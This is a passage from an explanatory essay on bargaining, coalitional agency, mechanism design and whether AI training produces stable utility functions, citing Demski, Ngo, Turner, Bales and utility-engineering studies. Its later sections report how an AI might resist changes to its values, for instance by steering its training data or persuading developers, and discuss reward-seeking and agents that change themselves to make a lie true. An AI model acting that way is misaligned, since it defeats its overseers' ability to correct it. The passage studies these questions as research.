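Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. The no-agreement point is what each hypothesis would get from a machine that updates in the ordinary way. In the last column, that is 90 for the puppy hypothesis and 100 for the rainbow hypothesis. The machine then chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over this point. He also suggests raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so that the result depends less on how we divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

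In the last column there is nothing to trade, because more puppies in either world mean fewer rainbows. The machine therefore makes what humans value, as it would have done without an agreement. Trade becomes possible if we change the example so that each product is worth twice as much in the other product's world. The machine then makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, and each hypothesis gets twice what it would have got without an agreement.

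The chosen policy is efficient, so by the complete class theorem it maximises expected utility for some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and contrasts it with the machine's "honest" prior of even odds. In the last column, the fair prior gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of 10/19, and all four policies then have the same expected utility, about 94.7. Demski points out that his machine satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, whereas Garrabrant's couple does not. The machine uses the product once, to choose a policy, while a geometrically rational agent uses it to rank every pair of lotteries.

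Demski's rule fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the machine also has one hypothesis that humans love spiders and another that they hate them just as much. Whatever helps one hurts the other, so a policy that leaves neither worse off gives both a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero for every permitted policy. The machine is therefore indifferent between making no agreement and swapping puppies for rainbows, even if the swap would double what the other two hypotheses get. In a broad enough set, every hypothesis has an opposite, so no policy benefits them all. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. He suggests that the policy might need to be efficient only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, designed so that it very probably includes the true human values.

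A commenter raised the more basic objection that always making rainbows was the right answer. If humans don't mind which world their favourite thing is in, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds meant that people cared equally about both products. But he meant the odds to describe uncertainty about a single set of true values. In that case, he argued, people should prefer the policy they know is better by their true values, whatever those are.

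The numbers in the last column don't support that reply. If the true values favour puppies, the bargain is worth 90 and always making rainbows is worth 0. If they favour rainbows, the bargain is worth 100 and always making rainbows is worth 200. The bargain ensures that humans never end up with nothing, but by the honest prior its expected utility is 5 units lower than the 100 from always making rainbows. It works like insurance, and an agent that maximises expected utility by its honest prior has no reason to accept it.

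## Agents as coalitions that go on bargaining

Garrabrant's couple and Demski's machine bargain once and then carry out the result. The parts of a mind might instead have to bargain again at each new decision. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a theory of this kind, which he calls coalitional agency, in which agents consist of parts that compete and cooperate under agreed procedures. Those parts consist of smaller parts in turn.

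### Minsky's agents and Ainslie's selves

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent alone. In a child playing with blocks, the agent Builder makes towers and the agent Wrecker knocks them down. Both belong to a larger agent, Play, which competes for control with others such as Eat and Sleep. If the conflict between Builder and Wrecker drags on, Play grows weaker and one of its rivals takes over. Minsky called this the principle of non-compromise. It does not resemble a weighted sum, because a lasting conflict ends with a rival taking control rather than a compromise between Builder and Wrecker.

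The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the mind by time instead. In an experiment published in 1974, he gave ten pigeons a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key, and a larger amount after a short wait if they left it alone. Most of them pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then added a key of another colour, which lit up earlier. Pecking it prevented the first key from becoming available, so the bird had to wait for the larger amount. Three birds pecked the early key consistently, but not when doing so left the first key available. Their preference therefore reversed as the small reward came closer. The other seven never learned to use the early key this way, so the experiment shows only that some pigeons can bind their later selves.

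Ainslie explained such reversals by how value falls with delay. In his model, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and every Saturday our nurse can either stay out late, which is worth 5 that evening, or go home early and enjoy Sunday with her father, which is worth 9 a day later. On Friday the late night is worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the Sunday is worth 9/3 = 3, so she plans to go home early. On Saturday evening the late night is worth 5 and the Sunday only 9/2 = 4.5, so she stays out. If value fell by the same fraction each day, her ranking could not reverse, because each extra day of delay would shrink both rewards in the same proportion.

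She can still keep her plan if she treats tonight as a precedent and expects to do on the next two Saturdays whatever she does on this one. Three late nights are then worth 5 + 5/8 + 5/15, or about 5.96, and three Sundays are worth 9/2 + 9/9 + 9/16, or about 6.06, so she goes home. Ainslie compared a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if the others then cheat too. Nobody enforces the nurse's rule, so it lasts only while she believes that one lapse will lead to more, and an excuse that applies to tonight alone can undo it.

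### Ngo's case against a final merger

Ngo first set out his theory in *Coalitional agency* (2024), where he was looking for a way to describe agents whose goals change as they learn. His example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven, but who then comes to think that neither souls nor heaven exist. If the believer's goal stayed fixed, he would have to act on more and more elaborate guesses about what would matter if God existed after all. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, for instance into avoiding torment while he is alive.

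The theory makes three assumptions. First, an agent's goals act like parts that look after their own interests and understand their situation. Second, the agent also has a general aim of making its goals more systematic, and this aim bargains with the others. Third, outside pressures affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily they can make binding agreements, but don't determine the result. Ngo concedes that none of these is obvious, and that the first becomes less plausible for smaller parts.

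In 2025 he approached the theory from another direction and asked what kind of coalition a group of expected utility maximisers would form. The standard answer is a single maximiser of a weighted sum. Ngo's case against it has four premises:

1. Once the parts have merged, nothing in a weighted sum protects the interests of any one of them.
2. Each part can lie about its utilities.
3. A part that does badly out of the agreement has a reason to break it.
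4. The parts can't foresee most of the decisions they will face.

Ngo supports the first premise with the example of a cake that goes entirely to Alice or entirely to Bob if their weights differ at all. He accepted his critics' replies about luck and diminishing returns, but said the merger fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. The case therefore rests mostly on the other three premises.

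The third is the easiest to accept. If Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide whose utility their successor will maximise, the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a mathematical study of how binding agreements grow until they include everyone, lists some remedies that software agents could easily use, such as deposits that they forfeit if they leave. But these remedies could trap Alice and Bob in a bad agreement, a risk that the paper's model excludes by assuming no private information, no mistakes and no changes in circumstances.

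The parts of one person have no deposits to forfeit if they break an agreement. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that a kind of symmetry could take the place of deposits. If I break my past self's promises, what will stop my future self from breaking mine? This is close to Ainslie's idea of a precedent and has the same weakness, since a later self may be under great pressure to break a promise that an earlier, more ignorant self made by mistake. Ngo leaves open whether many agents would settle on keeping their promises.

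### Why a sum rewards lying

We can check the second premise with numbers. Suppose part A gains 3 from option X and nothing from Y, while part B gains 5 from Y and nothing from X. A rule that picks the option with the larger total of reported gains chooses Y if both parts are honest. If A reports 6, the rule chooses X, and the true total falls from 5 to 3. B can then report 7, and A can report 8. If no report may exceed 10, both parts end up reporting 10, and breaking the tie with a coin toss gives a true total of 4 on average.

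Rescaling each part's utilities to run from 0 to 1 stops the exaggeration, but only by discarding information the rule depends on. In a choice between two options, each part would then give its favourite a 1 and the other a 0, so the result would be a tie whenever the two parts disagreed.

A better procedure charges any part whose report changes the decision the amount that the other part loses, according to that other part's own report. If A reports 6 and gets X, it pays 5 for something worth 3 to it. B gets Y by reporting honestly, pays 3 and is still 2 better off. The procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning that neither part can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other reports.

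The difficulty is where the payment goes. If it goes to A, A should report 4.9, so that B still wins but has to pay 4.9. To keep A honest, the payment must go to an outsider or disappear, so the pair loses 3 of the 5 units the decision was worth.

### Agreeing on procedures

Ngo concludes that parts which can't guarantee each other's honesty should agree on a decision procedure rather than on particular outcomes or weights. Each part might have sole charge of one type of decision, or a lottery might choose which part decides. The parts might vote whenever there are two options, or one part might choose another to put in charge. A part with a vote or an area of its own keeps some control over decisions that nobody considered when the agreement was made.

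In his best-known example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice can guarantee herself half the cake, by her own standards, if she cuts it into two pieces that she likes equally. But the procedure is only partly incentive-compatible. Bob does best by taking the piece he prefers, whereas Alice may gain by cutting dishonestly if she knows his tastes. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and she gets almost three quarters of the cake.

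The procedure can also be wasteful when Alice knows nothing about Bob. If she cares only about vanilla and he cares only about chocolate, she may divide both flavours evenly to be safe. Each then gets half of the flavour they like, although each could have had all of it.

For disagreements about values, Ngo favours voting by random ballot, in which each part's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that part's share of the votes. Suppose two parts, A and B, each have half the votes. A's utilities are 10 for X, 8 for a compromise Z and 0 for Y, while B's are 10 for Y, 8 for Z and 0 for X.

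| A names | B names | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 5 | 5 |
| Z | Z | 8 | 8 |
| X | Z | 9 | 4 |
| Z | Y | 4 | 9 |

Whatever B does, A does better by naming X, its true favourite, and B likewise does better by naming Y. Honest voting therefore gives each part 5 when both could have had 8. Ngo finds this attractive because it gives pairs of parts a reason to bargain and switch their votes to a compromise together. He admits that it also gives them a reason to start from extreme positions. The bargain also needs a binding promise, since the table shows that either part gains 1 by breaking it, yet the procedure was supposed to make such promises less important.

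Ngo proposes auctions for choosing actions and prediction markets for beliefs. In the auctions, the parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive its reward, so a part that bids 6 for a reward of 3 loses 3. In the markets, they trade shares that pay 1 if an event occurs. If a share in rain costs 0.6 and a part gives rain a probability of 0.8, it expects to gain 0.2 by buying one, and its purchase pushes up the price. The parts vote on values because no later event can settle whether the nurse's career matters more than her father. One commenter doubted that the parts would always bid honestly, since a part might overbid now to mislead the others and profit later.

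Ngo hypothesises that maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. We could then describe the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. As evidence, he cites Critch's rule, under which parts with different beliefs gain or lose influence depending on how well they predict. But Critch derived the rule from a single efficient policy with fixed starting weights, so it supports the case for a weighted sum at least as well.

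### What private information costs

Alice owns a book that Bob might buy. It is worth *c* to her and *v* to him. Each of them knows only their own value, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. They should trade whenever *v* is higher than *c*. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, when the possible values overlap in this way and are independent of each other, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

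1. Each side does best by being honest, given what it believes about the other.
2. Neither side has to take part if it expects to lose.
3. No outsider has to contribute money.
4. They trade whenever the buyer values the thing more.

Suppose the book is worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob. Charging Bob 0.4 keeps him honest because his own report doesn't affect the price, and paying Alice 0.6 keeps her honest for the same reason. Each of them then gains 0.2, but the trade creates only 0.2 in total, so somebody else has to supply the other 0.2. Other payments can also keep both sides honest, but the proof shows that if trade is always efficient and nobody expects to lose by taking part, the average shortfall can't be smaller than it is with these.

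Without an outsider, they have to give up some trades. Suppose they each write down a price and trade at the midpoint if Bob's is at least as high as Alice's. In one equilibrium, Alice asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and Bob offers 2v/3 + 1/12. With the values above, she asks for 0.52, he offers 0.48, and they miss a trade that would have helped both. In general they trade only if the book is worth at least 1/4 more to Bob than to Alice. Their average total gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if they could see each other's values, a loss of about 16 per cent. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure satisfying the first three conditions does better.

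Both sides exaggerate in this procedure, but an honest procedure can give the same results. A machine could ask Alice and Bob for their true values and work out the exaggerated prices for them. They would have no reason to lie to it, because it already exaggerates by the amount that suits them best. In his Nobel lecture, Myerson explained that this idea, the revelation principle, lets economists describe all the equilibria of all possible procedures. For example, if no honest procedure can get the loss below 16 per cent, then no system of haggling, voting or bidding can either.

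This strongly supports Ngo's second premise. If Alice and Bob can't verify each other's utilities, then under these conditions they can't build the merged agent that an outside observer would recommend. It is less clear that the parts of one mind meet these conditions. They may have nothing that works like money, except perhaps influence over later decisions, and they usually can't leave.

If the two sides commit before they learn their own values, the second condition no longer applies and full efficiency is possible. Suppose Bob always pays Alice (v² − c²)/2 + 1/4, whether or not they trade (a negative figure means that she pays him), and they trade whenever *v* is higher than *c*. Honesty is best for both, and each expects to gain 1/12 when they commit. But if Bob then learns that the book is worthless to him, he expects to lose 1/12 and would like to get out. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient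 and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how private information and the timing of commitment are linked. The nurse's ambition and her love for her father may never have had the chance to commit this early, because each was already part of her before there was anything to agree on.

### Building the successor together

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied to Ngo with a method, which he credits to Tim Freeman, for an agent A to prove to another agent B that it runs a certain program. A agrees to be replaced by a new agent that runs that program, and both A and B watch every step as it is built. A then hands over all its resources to the new agent and shuts down. If both programs contain utility functions, A and B can use the same method to build a single successor that maximises an agreed sum of those functions, and neither has to trust the other's word.

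Ngo objected that this works only if the program states its utility function openly. Inspecting a neural network's code wouldn't reveal its goals, and people can't inspect each other's minds at all. He also objected that A can make a lie true by changing itself. In the earlier choice between X and Y, A gained 3 from X. If A first turns itself into an agent that really gains 6 from X, B can check every line of the new program and still lose Y. The original A is happy to be replaced, because its successor will get X.

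Dai answered that the two sides would then have to agree on a way to find out what each had originally wanted, perhaps from records of its training, and that a superintelligent machine could probably make a good guess. Ngo doubted this for two agents of similar intelligence, because they may get better at lying as fast as they get better at detecting lies. Another participant thought such agents would develop ways to open themselves to inspection if the other side did the same. That would remove most of the losses described in the last subsection. The reply is therefore weak unless the agents can reveal what they originally wanted.

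### Whether coalitions collapse into a single leader

One critic accepted that minds may contain parts but denied that this matters much to how minds behave. A chess program can search through moves and score positions without any parts that bargain. If every agent consists of smaller agents, the division also has to stop somewhere. Ngo replied that it stops at parts with very simple jobs. A part that picks up a cup might have a utility of 1 if it succeeds within the next second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. He is willing to call such parts limited utility maximisers.

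The critic also argued that a well-organised coalition ends up acting as one agent. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, each with its own job, but people mistake it for a single jellyfish because the organisms work together closely. Parts that bargain as equals might choose a leader at random and let it maximise its own utility.

Ngo called a random leader very inefficient. In the table of votes, each part expects 5 if A or B takes charge at random, but would get 8 from the compromise. A leader that maximised the sum of both utilities would choose the compromise, because its total is 16 rather than 10. Ngo accepts that this can be efficient, and gives the example of a marriage in which one partner makes every decision and takes full account of the other's wishes. But he doubts that the other partner would agree to it, because nothing would oblige the one in charge to keep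 considering those wishes. People and countries often keep some power for themselves even when divided control is wasteful.

Ngo also thinks that divided control helps agents whose parts understand the world in different terms. One part may produce a clever plan that a second part can't fault on the plan's own terms, even though the second part's long experience suggests that it will fail. Forcing both parts into a single model could lose that warning. Ngo concedes that an agent able to plan perfectly wouldn't need the warning, and that in that case coalitions and expected utility maximisers behave alike. On this point he and his critic disagree mainly about how far real agents are from perfect planning.

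### The search for a mathematical theory

Critics have also complained that the theory has too little mathematics to test, and Ngo himself has described his ideas as vague and tentative. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offered a first set of theorems. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to various outcomes and treat the logarithm of each probability as that outcome's utility, so an agent prefers outcomes it considers more likely. This choice is based on neural networks, which are trained to give high probabilities to their training text. They combine the parts into a whole by taking a weighted geometric average of the parts' probabilities, as Dietrich did with beliefs. A part benefits if its expected utility is higher under the whole's probabilities than under its own.

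With only two outcomes, such a coalition can't make one member better off without harming the other. Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 0.8 to dinner and 0.2 to a film, while Bob assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The coalition settles on a probability of dinner between 0.6 and 0.8. Since both prefer dinner, Bob gains because it becomes more likely than under his own choice, and Alice loses because it becomes less likely than under hers.

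With three outcomes, Alice and Bob can both gain. Suppose Alice gives dinner a probability of 70 per cent, a concert 29.9 per cent and chess 0.1 per cent, while Bob swaps the figures for the concert and chess. With equal weights, the whole gives dinner about 95 per cent, because each of them nearly rules out the other's second choice. Alice's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53, and so does Bob's. Lee and colleagues proved that an ordinary average of the probabilities can never benefit everyone in this way, and that some groups of agents can't all benefit under any weights.

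These theorems describe when parts would be glad to combine, but they leave out most of what Ngo wanted from a theory of coalitions. In them, the parts don't lie, break promises or choose a procedure. The whole's utility function is again a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, because the logarithm of a weighted geometric average is a weighted sum of logarithms (apart from a constant).

### The best procedure also has weights

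The weighted sum also appears, in a more general form, when we compare procedures instead of outcomes. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguished six kinds of efficiency, based on what people know when we measure their welfare and whether we count only procedures that give them a reason to be honest.

Suppose we consider only procedures under which honesty is best for each part. If honesty is best under each of two procedures, it is still best when a coin toss decides between them. So the expected utilities that such procedures can give the parts form a convex set, just as the nurse's options and their lotteries formed a triangle, and the hyperplane argument applies again. Any procedure that is efficient among these maximises a weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities, subject to the constraint that honesty must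 be best for each part.

In the sale of the book, for example, trading only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 maximises the equally weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected gains, given the first three conditions. When the book is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, they don't trade, even though trading would raise the sum of their actual utilities. Someone who knew both values and saw only that decision would call the pair wasteful.

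Their decisions fit a fixed formula. The pair trades as if the book were worth 4c/3 to Alice and (4v − 1)/3 to Bob, or 0.53 and 0.47 in this case. Economists call these adjusted figures virtual values. The pair therefore still maximises something, although private information changes what it appears to maximise. A defender of fixed utility functions can fairly say that a coalition which chose its procedure well is another agent with constant weights. Ngo can reply that the weights apply to whole procedures, and that the coalition's choices between outcomes don't maximise any sum of its members' real utilities.

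The parts may also want to change the procedure later. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone votes to reject an efficient procedure. By the time of the vote, each part knows its own situation, and they may all prefer another rule for the case that has come up, even if that rule would be worse in other cases. A coalition that goes on bargaining needs a procedure that survives such votes, which Holmstrom and Myerson call a durable procedure. They proved that some procedures are both durable and efficient, so reopening the agreement need not be wasteful.

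### Unforeseen decisions and changing parts

All of this assumes that the parts can list the situations they might face and assign probabilities to them. Ngo's fourth premise is that they can't. A complete policy doesn't help with a decision that nobody thought of. A merged utility function does better, because it can still score a new outcome if each part's own function can. But weights that seemed fair for the expected decisions may be very unfair for the ones the agent actually faces.

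Suppose Alice and Bob merge with equal weights, each expecting to be favoured in some decisions. They then face a hundred decisions of a kind they hadn't foreseen, each a choice between 1.1 for Alice and 1 for Bob. The merged agent favours Alice every time, so she gets 110 and he gets nothing. If they had agreed to take turns, she would have got 55 and he 50. Taking turns wastes nothing here, because the rate of exchange between them never changes. When the rate does change from one decision to the next, taking turns can leave them both worse off, as the example of (1, 1) and (4, 4) showed. Bob might accept that loss as insurance against decisions he can't foresee.

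However, parties can agree on a simple procedure even when they have foresight. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in *Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts*, point to models in which the best complete contract reduces to a simple arrangement such as a property right, an option to buy or one party's authority over the other. They argue that if people can assign probabilities to their own future gains and losses, it need not matter that they can't describe the events that will cause them. Bob might not know what decisions are coming but still have a good idea of how much he stands to lose. The fourth premise is therefore strongest when the parts can't foresee even how much will be at stake for them.

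The parts may also change, as the believer's goal did when he stopped believing in heaven. A weighted sum keeps counting a utility function whose outcomes no longer make sense. A procedure can continue if the agreement specifies which new goal inherits the old one's vote. This is hard to settle, because a part could gain votes by dividing. Suppose the nurse's ambition splits into a wish to run a ward and a wish to do research. If each part has one vote, her career now has two votes and her father only one.

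The geometric average avoids this if the two new parts split the old part's weight between them and their combined probabilities match the old part's. Lee and colleagues proved that the whole is then unchanged. They also proved that a part can benefit from joining a whole while one of its own smaller parts loses. For example, the nurse's ambition might gain from an agreement with her love for her father, even though one part of that ambition, her wish to do research, would have done better without the agreement.

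## Whether training pushes systems towards a stable utility function

The arguments so far concern what a rational agent or coalition would do. Engineers train AI systems, however, and the theorems don't settle what training produces. An argument about training could show that a system chooses consistently within one setting, that it has the same utilities in every setting, or that it resists later changes to them. The first and third can hold without the second. For example, a cleaning robot might trade litter against broken cups at one steady rate in offices and another in homes, and resist any attempt to alter either rate.

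### Why the score need not become the goal

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a person or another program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by a high score become more likely in similar situations. The simplest methods, known as policy gradients, move the parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, by a distance proportional to the score, which engineers call the reward. The network can learn this way without representing the reward.

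Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward need not become the system's goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. At those moments the robot is mostly processing information about litter, so training strengthens its habits of spotting litter and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it.

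Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot scores only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours reaching red things as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce creatures that aim to pass on as many as possible.

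Theorems also show that some learning algorithms must arrive at the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems depend on exploration that no real system could carry out, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

Later replies narrowed Turner's argument. The question post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A clear case is a system that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. He had not analysed networks that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Such a network already has a concept of reward, so training could strengthen thoughts about getting it. Turner has since accepted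 this point and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

Even in its original form, the argument shows only that we can't infer a system's utility function from its reward. A trained system could still have a stable utility function, as a robot would if its utility function concerned only clean floors. A system that did adopt its reward as a goal might still not pursue what its designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with the means they believe will achieve them.

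### How training penalises waste

Training can make a system more consistent without making reward its goal, as long as inconsistency lowers the score. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 1 for each piece of litter it collects and loses 6 for each cup it breaks. In offices it will break a cup to reach more than three pieces of litter, but in homes only to reach more than ten. One day it can break a cup to reach five pieces in an office, and another cup to reach eight pieces in a home. It breaks only the office cup and collects five pieces. If it had broken only the home cup, it would have collected eight pieces and still broken just one cup.

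If the robot trains on both jobs, the score pushes both its rates into the range between five and eight. If it trains only in offices, the score does not directly correct its rate in homes. If the trainers take off more points for cups broken in homes, the robot will learn two different rates. So training pushes towards consistent choices in the settings it covers, but towards the same utilities across settings only if the trainers score them all the same way. This argument gives no reason to expect resistance to later change, since more training with a different score would move the rates again.

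Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes other pressures in the same direction. Engineers work to make systems more competent, developers and customers keep the most competent ones, and AI will probably help to improve its successors. If inconsistency makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems more consistent. Competition can also penalise wasteful behaviour that training did not remove, for instance if customers return robots that break too many cups at home.

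### What full consistency would cost

The traditional argument goes further and predicts that advanced AI will satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because otherwise someone could use a money pump against it. Bales rejects this prediction. He begins with the continuity axiom, for which nobody has found a money pump. A system that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. The payment does reduce the risk, so it isn't a certain loss, though it may look foolish.

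For the other axioms, Bales argues that protection against money pumps is worth less than it seems. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have something to trade. If the inconsistency concerns a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs a supply of it. Ordinary events can sometimes lead a system into the same losses without an exploiter, but that is a reason to remove only the inconsistencies that events are likely to expose. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect a system against fraud, threats or a trader who understands the stock market better.

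Successful organisations often lack this protection. Suppose Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z from best to worst, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. If the three form a company board that decides by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards vote this way, even though companies compete fiercely. Bales suggests that either the danger is small in practice or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

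Removing a system's inconsistencies also takes effort that could instead go into teaching it to understand finance or recognise fraud. Calculating expected utilities exactly can be impossible. If a system describes the world by 300 yes-or-no facts, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that only acts as if it had done the calculation must still have solved the problem somehow. A system can instead use a coarser description or an approximation, but then it may miss details that matter.

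Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that more intelligent agents notice more differences between outcomes, so they have more preferences to keep consistent. He doesn't regard this as decisive.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full consistency plausibly outweigh its benefits. He expects training only to bring AI closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would be, mainly in situations that arise often or carry a serious risk of exploitation. This would make AI consistent within common settings without giving it a single utility function for all of them. His weighing of drawbacks and benefits is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it could change. He notes that an exploiter with access to a system's code might find weaknesses more easily, and that with enough effort developers might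 not have to choose between consistency and other improvements.

### Values that become more systematic

Another argument for convergence is that a system might reorganise its own values. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes how an agent could come to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest example for values is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power in general.

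Ngo thinks the result depends on a trade-off between simplicity and keeping existing values. Training tends to favour simple solutions that apply to new cases, and developers may strengthen this tendency so that skills carry over to new tasks. But each training step changes a network only a little, and developers want systems whose behaviour doesn't shift suddenly.

This argument would show that a system has the same utilities across settings, including settings outside training, which the argument about waste can't cover. Two separate rules, such as "don't lie" and "don't hurt people", may give no answer when they conflict in an unfamiliar case, but a single broad value can give one. The argument doesn't show that the system resists change, though, because the process changes what the system values.

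A commenter objected that a mind that values X, Y and Z has no reason to care about a simpler value W for its own sake, even if W covers all three. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may try to improve the economy because this would help them, without coming to love the economy. Ngo replied that the earlier values are often too vague to keep exactly as they were. A person whose rules against lying and hurting people conflict has to work out what the rules require, and a broader value helps them decide.

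His reply explains why values might become more precise, but not why they must become simpler. Another commenter suggested that a person could handle each conflict by adding an exception, as chess experts do when they refine the rules they learned as beginners. Someone who did this would choose consistently in familiar cases, but the growing list of exceptions might not cover a new one.

Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. If an AI values resources in general but then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, it may come to value only money. It would then treat food or land differently than its earlier values implied, even though both sets of values led to the same choices in training.

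### Drives that depend on context

Quintin Pope and Turner's shard theory gives less reason to expect one utility function. On this view, reinforcement builds many separate drives, called shards, and each becomes active in situations like those where training strengthened it. A robot might have one shard that responds to litter, another to fragile objects and a third to people nearby. Its behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strongly.

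Such a robot could choose consistently in offices, where the same shards are active each day. In homes, seeing a child might strengthen the shard for fragile objects and change the rate at which the robot trades litter against cups. If each shard had a utility function and a constant strength, the robot would maximise the weighted sum of these functions. In shard theory, however, the strengths change with the situation. The earlier section on constant weights showed that such changes can be wasteful, but training corrects them only where the waste lowers the score.

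In *Value systematization*, Ngo accepts much of this picture but thinks it understates how far the shards may change one another. Negotiations between shards could leave some with almost no influence. For example, a person who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful. Her shard for honesty would have lost its influence even though nobody had trained her to lie.

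The drives could also work well together without sharing an ultimate goal. Ngo (2026), in *distributed vs centralized agents*, gives the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. They could appoint a leader, or rely on a shared habit of honesty to find out how many others hate him. If the parts of an AI coordinated in the second way, they could avoid some kinds of waste without merging their goals.

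### Resistance to later change

Turner argues that a robot that can foresee the effects of training has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would change what the robot cares about. This familiar reason for preserving one's goals doesn't require a single utility function. A robot with one rate in offices and another in homes could have a reason to protect both.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo uses the same point against his strongest argument for convergence. The argument is that as an AI becomes more intelligent, it will keep simplifying its goals until it wants only to fill the world with copies of some tiny pattern. But he says that people may prevent this, or the AI may do so by protecting the goals it already has. It could influence which data it trains on, choose what to try during training, or persuade its developers to train it differently.

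An AI's resistance to changes in its values can work against convergence on a single simple function. An AI that starts protecting its values early may preserve a disorderly collection of them, while one that starts only after its values have become systematic may preserve something much closer to a fixed utility function. Ngo expects early advanced systems to be more reluctant than people to simplify their values, because these systems have more room to store complicated ones.

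An AI that designs its successor faces a similar choice. Bales considers one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences would have to lack at least one of these preferences. If it preferred A to C, for example, it would pay to exchange C for A, and the original AI would regard both the payment and the exchange as losses. So if the original cares about which outcome occurs and not about who brings it about, it has a reason not to give its successor transitive preferences.

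The 2026 theorem about reflectively stable agents doesn't show that unstable systems eventually produce a stable one. If they keep appointing successors unlike themselves, the changes would stop once a stable system appeared, but one might never appear. A system could also do well on every training task and still violate the theorem's first axiom, for instance by basing its choices partly on what happened earlier.

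## What measurements of trained models show

Researchers can check whether language models, the networks behind chatbots, behave like the invented cleaning robot that had one exchange rate for offices and another for homes. They ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether one utility function fits the answers. Most of these studies test whether a model chooses consistently within one setting. Fewer test whether its utilities are the same in every setting, and hardly any test whether it resists attempts to change them.

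### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, began with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They gave a model two of these at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked about each pair ten times, and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

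A model often answers the same question differently on different occasions, so a plain ranking won't fit. They therefore used a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies around a fixed average from one question to the next. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and the variation follows a bell curve, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

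where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1 gives a value below z.

Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 2 and a horse 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The kayak's utility minus the horse's averages 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so this difference has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The horse has the higher utility only when the difference falls below zero, which is one standard deviation under its average. This happens 16 per cent of the time, so the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

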